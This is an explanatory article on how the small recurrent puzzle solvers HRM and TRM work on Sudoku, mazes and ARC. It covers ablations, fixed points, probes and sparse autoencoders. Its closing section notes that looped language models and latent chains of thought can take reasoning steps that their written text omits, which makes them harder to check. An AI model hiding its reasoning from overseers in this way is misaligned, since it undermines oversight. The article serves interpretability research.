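The Sudoku and maze networks each learned from only 1,000 puzzles, although the Sudoku training added 1,000 shuffled versions of every puzzle. The ARC scores are for public puzzles. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% and 2%, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of ARC Prize's own tests. Current language models score far higher on ARC, but they are also far larger than these networks.

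### Repetition matters more than hierarchy

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize also changed parts of HRM to find out which ones its score depended on. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary, training HRM over many passes instead of one raised its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 from 19% to 39%. Using the two-speed design instead of an ordinary transformer raised accuracy much less, from 35.7% to 39.0%.

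Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found the same on Sudoku. A transformer that repeatedly updated a single state solved 51.4% of the puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a one-pass transformer of the same size solved at most 0.4%. The 51.4% comes from the best of several saved versions of the network, and the others solved between 25.4% and 34.4%, so it doesn't show that one state is better than HRM's two. But picking the best version can't explain the gap with the one-pass transformer, because even the worst version solved 25.4%.

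TRM drops the hierarchy and uses one two-layer network for both updates:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \ \text{ six times, then } \ y \leftarrow f(y + z).$$

Here $y$ is the current answer and $z$ is working memory. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM's two states already served these purposes, with the slow state encoding the answer. A version of TRM with no attention heads reached 87.4% on Sudoku but solved no mazes. Its Sudoku accuracy fell to 71.9% when only one state carried over between passes, to 77.6% when seven did, and to 82.4% when the two updates used separate networks.

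If the slow state holds an answer, people can turn it back into a grid at any point. Wang, Li and colleagues did this for a few puzzles. In mazes, HRM seemed to mark several possible paths and then remove the bad ones. In Sudoku, it filled in digits and later erased some, which the researchers compared to a search that backtracks from dead ends. On an ARC puzzle, it changed the grid a little at a time. These grids make HRM more readable than most networks, but they only show what changed between two moments, without showing why it changed.

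### An answer that should stay put

HRM's training relies on the idea of a fixed point, a state that an update leaves unchanged. For example, starting from 1 and repeatedly replacing the number $x$ with the average of $x$ and $4/x$ gives 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006. The results settle at 2, which the rule leaves unchanged because the average of 2 and 4/2 is 2. Starting from −1, the results settle at −2. Both 2 and −2 are fixed points, and the starting number determines which one the calculation reaches.

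Wang, Li and colleagues assumed that HRM's states settle in a similar way. To adjust a stored value, training has to estimate how that value affected the error, and tracing the effect back through every update takes a lot of memory. Once the states reach a fixed point, the last update of each is enough for a reasonable estimate, so HRM uses only those. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM makes only four updates before relying on this estimate, and that the states in the original paper's plots were still changing. TRM's Sudoku accuracy rose from 56.5% to 87.4% when training traced the error through a full round of seven updates instead of using this estimate.

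Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption that a correct answer is a fixed point, which means HRM should leave a solved Sudoku unchanged. It did so on the very hard puzzles in the test set. But when they blanked out one row or just one cell of a complete grid, HRM kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. In one case, it had the answer after the first two passes and then replaced correct digits with wrong ones. In a few cases, it got a puzzle with a single empty cell wrong on every pass. Nothing in HRM's design forces it to copy the digits it is given.

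Ren and Liu blame the training data. It contained only very hard puzzles, so HRM had little practice with nearly finished grids. Adding an easier copy of each puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. A person who can solve hard Sudokus can also fill in one cell, because the same rules apply to both, so before this change HRM's score on hard puzzles was poor evidence that it had learned those rules in a general form.

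### Long plateaus and sudden solutions

Ren and Liu found that HRM's error on a single puzzle drops quickly at first, then stays level for many passes until it either falls suddenly to zero or the passes run out. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly, which makes it look as though every pass improves the answer a little.

Ren and Liu plotted HRM's states on a plane and found that the unsolved puzzles also differed. In some, the state wandered without settling. In others, it settled on a wrong answer, called a false fixed point, much as the calculation above settles on −2 when we want 2. They examined one puzzle with both a true and a false fixed point. HRM found the solution in one or two passes when they started it near the true one, but when they started it near the false one, it stayed there for many passes or for good.

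Ren and Liu counted the conflicts in this puzzle's false answer, meaning the extra copies of a digit in any row, column or box. Along a straight line from the false fixed point to the true one, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. A solver that accepted only changes that reduced conflicts would therefore get stuck at the false answer. But Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM works by reducing this count.

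They call HRM's behaviour guessing because most passes make no visible progress and HRM tends to stay at the first fixed point it finds, right or wrong. If that is correct, giving it more attempts should help. They generated more attempts by renaming the digits, for example swapping all 3s and 7s, then reversing the change in the answer, and by using ten versions of the network saved at different times during training. The final answer was the most common one among the attempts that HRM's halting output marked as finished.

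| Changes to HRM | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0 |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9 |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2 |
| Renamed digits | 73.2 |
| Ten saved versions and renamed digits | 85.4 |
| All three | 96.9 |

The benefit of extra attempts is weak evidence of guessing, since voting over several attempts also helps language models that write out long chains of reasoning. The effect of renaming the digits is stronger evidence. Renaming doesn't change the logic of a Sudoku, and HRM was trained on renamed puzzles, yet it must have solved some versions of a puzzle and failed others. A solver that applied the rules of Sudoku to any nine symbols would have done equally well on every version.

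The guessing explanation fits mazes less well. HRM usually solved a maze within the first few passes or not at all, and long plateaus were rare. Most failures came from states that did not remain stable. Extra attempts still raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%, and almost all of that gain came from the saved versions of the model.

TRM behaves much like HRM. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) ran TRM on several kinds of pencil puzzle and found that some runs reached the solution quickly, some reached it after a delay, and some failed. They then added a little random noise to the model's states on every pass. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed in the same wrong region, and the other eight escaped and found the solution.

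A majority vote would have missed those eight. But TRM has an output, trained to predict whether the current answer is right, that developers normally use only during training. When Sghaier and colleagues used this output to choose among 100 runs, accuracy on their validation puzzles rose from 80.0% to 94.6%, compared with 86.2% for voting. At least one run was right on 96.0% of the puzzles, so this method rarely missed an available correct answer. TRM's state therefore contained good information about whether the answer was right, which the usual procedure never used. Using the same computing power for one run of 1,600 passes raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 83.4%. A hundred times as many passes should have helped more if every pass were a useful step towards the solution.

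### What the two states carry

Ren and Liu treated each pass as a single step, without separating the fast state from the slow one. Rodrigues and Kang separated the two using the interventions described earlier, setting a state to zero, freezing it, or replacing it with one from another time or another puzzle.

On Sudoku, HRM holds its answer in the slow state. It normally got 81.8% of the cells right. Setting the slow state to zero on the first pass lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and doing so on the last pass lowered it by 26.0. Setting the fast state to zero on any one pass reduced it by at most about 1 point, but doing so on every pass reduced it by 19.3. HRM evidently relies on the fast state but can rebuild it quickly, as one would expect of working memory.

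Swapping states between puzzles had the largest effect. When Rodrigues and Kang inserted another puzzle's slow state on the fifth pass, cell accuracy fell by 60.6 points, from 78.3% to about 18%. That is not far above the 11% of cells on which two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree by chance. The output shifted towards the other puzzle, and HRM overwrote some of the given digits. Swapping the fast state on the same pass lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

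On mazes, by contrast, inserting another maze's fast state on the fifth pass or later reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Inserting another maze's slow state made little difference until the last pass, when it reduced the share by 26 points. So the fast state carries the path while HRM computes it, and the slow state matters most when HRM reads out the answer. The two states don't have the fixed roles of planner and calculator that Wang, Li and colleagues designed them for.

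The maze results also show why one kind of intervention isn't enough. Setting the fast state to zero on a single pass never lowered the score by more than 4.5 points, which on its own would suggest that the state hardly matters. HRM can presumably recover more easily from a missing path than from a wrong one.

### Facts that are easy to read but hard to locate

Rodrigues and Kang next trained probes to read individual facts from the states. By the last pass, the probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku digit had a duplicate in its row, and with 95.7% accuracy whether a maze answer contained a valid path. On ARC-AGI-2, they predicted with 97.2% accuracy whether a cell's colour should change.

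Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The probe that predicted whether a Sudoku cell was correct scored 82.5%, but HRM gets about 82% of cells right, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have scored about the same. The figure for changed colours may have a similar explanation, because in many ARC puzzles most of the grid doesn't change.

When Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions that the Sudoku and maze probes had found, HRM's answers changed no more than when they removed random directions. Researchers have likewise found that language models don't always use the information that probes can read from them. The result doesn't prove that HRM ignores conflicts between digits, because each removal took out one direction from a state with 512 numbers per cell, and a fact spread over several directions would survive.

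Sparse autoencoders did not find a small set of important features either. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when Rodrigues and Kang removed the 50 most active features or 50 random ones.

| Puzzles | Measure | Top 50 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes | Valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

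They conclude that HRM's computation is spread across its states instead of depending on a few features, but another explanation also fits these numbers. In the Sudoku autoencoder they analysed, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were active on fewer than one input in a thousand, if at all. If the 50 random features came from the whole set, about 44 would usually have been inactive, and removing those would have done almost nothing.

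Yet removing the top features lowered accuracy as much as removing random ones. Both removals also replaced HRM's state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and the copying errors alone could have lowered accuracy. These errors could also explain why a version of HRM trained with a different method lost 29.64 points without the top features and 29.63 without the random ones. Passing the state through the autoencoder without removing anything would show how much of the loss comes from copying.

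### Guessing or iterative refinement?

Rodrigues and Kang say HRM refines a solution step by step, taking the puzzle's constraints into account. But much of their evidence is averages, which Ren and Liu showed can mislead. If four Sudokus each start with 20 wrong cells and HRM solves each one suddenly on a different pass, the average number of wrong cells falls gradually even though no single puzzle was solved gradually.

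| Pass | Puzzle A | Puzzle B | Puzzle C | Puzzle D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average number of wrong cells falls by five on every pass, as it would if HRM corrected five cells in every puzzle each time. A steady rise in average accuracy is therefore consistent with both accounts.

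Some of Rodrigues and Kang's interventions have the same problem. Freezing the slow state lowered accuracy by up to 9.1 points when done early and by less when done later. The later drop could be smaller because each answer was closer to complete, as the refinement account holds, or because HRM had already solved more of the puzzles, as the guessing account holds. Moving a slow state from the last pass to the third raised accuracy by 0.6 points, but every pass uses the same network, so this mostly amounts to giving HRM extra passes. Both accounts predict that extra passes help a little on average.

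The swaps between puzzles are more relevant. After receiving another puzzle's slow state on the fifth pass, HRM had 11 passes left and still received its own puzzle's digits as input. A solver that steadily removed conflicts should have repaired much of the damage, but HRM mostly kept the other puzzle's answer. It did far better when the slow state was blank. This supports Ren and Liu's claim that HRM gets stuck on a wrong answer once it holds one. It also supports Rodrigues and Kang's claim that later passes build on the slow state, since a network that started over on every pass would have been unaffected by the swap.

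HRM seems to hold a complete candidate answer and revise it as a whole until it stops changing, so "guessing" is too strong if it means that the passes are independent attempts. This resembles local search, which starts from a filled-in grid and keeps making changes that reduce the number of conflicts. Both methods get stuck on answers that are nearly right, and fresh starts help both. Each of HRM's revisions depends on the last one, so the process has steps, but they may not be deductions that a person could check, such as "this cell must be 4 because the row already has every other digit".

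The sudden solutions don't rule out hidden progress, either. HRM adds no randomness during a run, so a state that reached a fixed point could never leave it. When HRM seemed stuck and then reached the solution, its state must still have been changing.

An experimenter could look for deductions on single puzzles. Suppose a row has two empty cells that need a 4 and a 7. If HRM's state has 4 in the first cell, the experimenter could change it to 7 and see whether the second cell becomes 4 on the next pass. According to Rodrigues and Kang, Miyanishi and Morimura ran a related experiment in which they disturbed the states of HRM and TRM and measured how far the effects spread across the grid.

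### Where is the rule in an ARC puzzle?

Sudoku and maze puzzles test stepwise reasoning but not abstract reasoning. Their rules are the same in every puzzle, so HRM never has to infer a new one from a few examples. ARC puzzles require this, but Rodrigues and Kang applied only probes and sparse autoencoders to ARC-AGI-2. They did not freeze, zero or swap HRM's states there, because the puzzles differ so much that the results would be hard to interpret. Their work therefore does not show whether the slow state holds a rule, a draft of the output grid, or both.

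HRM's training gives reason to doubt that it infers ARC rules during its passes. It sees one input grid at a time, and only the puzzle's tag indicates which rule to apply. The examples influence HRM by changing the tag and the network's stored values during training, so HRM learns whatever it knows about the rule before the test begins. The passes could then just apply the rule. Wang, Li and colleagues also report that extra passes at test time, which helped on Sudoku, made little difference on ARC. They think most ARC puzzles need too few changes to the grid for extra passes to help much.

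Swapping tags would directly test whether a tag carries a rule or memorised answers. An experimenter could give HRM the input grid of the falling-blocks puzzle with the tag of a puzzle that turns the grid upside down. If the tag carries the rule, HRM should turn the blocks upside down. If HRM produces something from the other puzzle's training grids instead, the tag carries memorised answers. The experimenter could also swap the slow state halfway through a run to test whether the rule has moved there.

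### Language models that loop

Developers are now building the same idea into language models. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) puts HRM's repeated updates inside a compact model trained on ordinary text. *Mimir* (2026) describes a model with about 1.8 billion parameters that, like HRM, has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part runs several times for each update of the slow part, and the text enters through the slow part's state. Much less is public about the looped design that Fortune reported for GPT-6 Astra.

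Another approach is a latent chain of thought, in which internal states replace written reasoning. Rodrigues and Kang mention two examples, Coconut and Heima. In Coconut, the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary language model feeds in the word it has just written. Heima compresses its reasoning into a shorter series of internal states. In the squaring example, such a model would pass on a state that stands for 5 without writing "5".

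Both approaches weaken the argument that a model must write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, because a model using either approach can take several steps between one written word and the next. Its text may look complete but omit those steps.

Hidden steps will probably be harder to check in language than in Sudoku. Ren and Liu could turn HRM's state into a grid after any pass, compare it with the only correct solution and count the conflicts. Half-finished reasoning about a medical case has no such solution to compare it with, so an experimenter would first have to work out what the state should contain.
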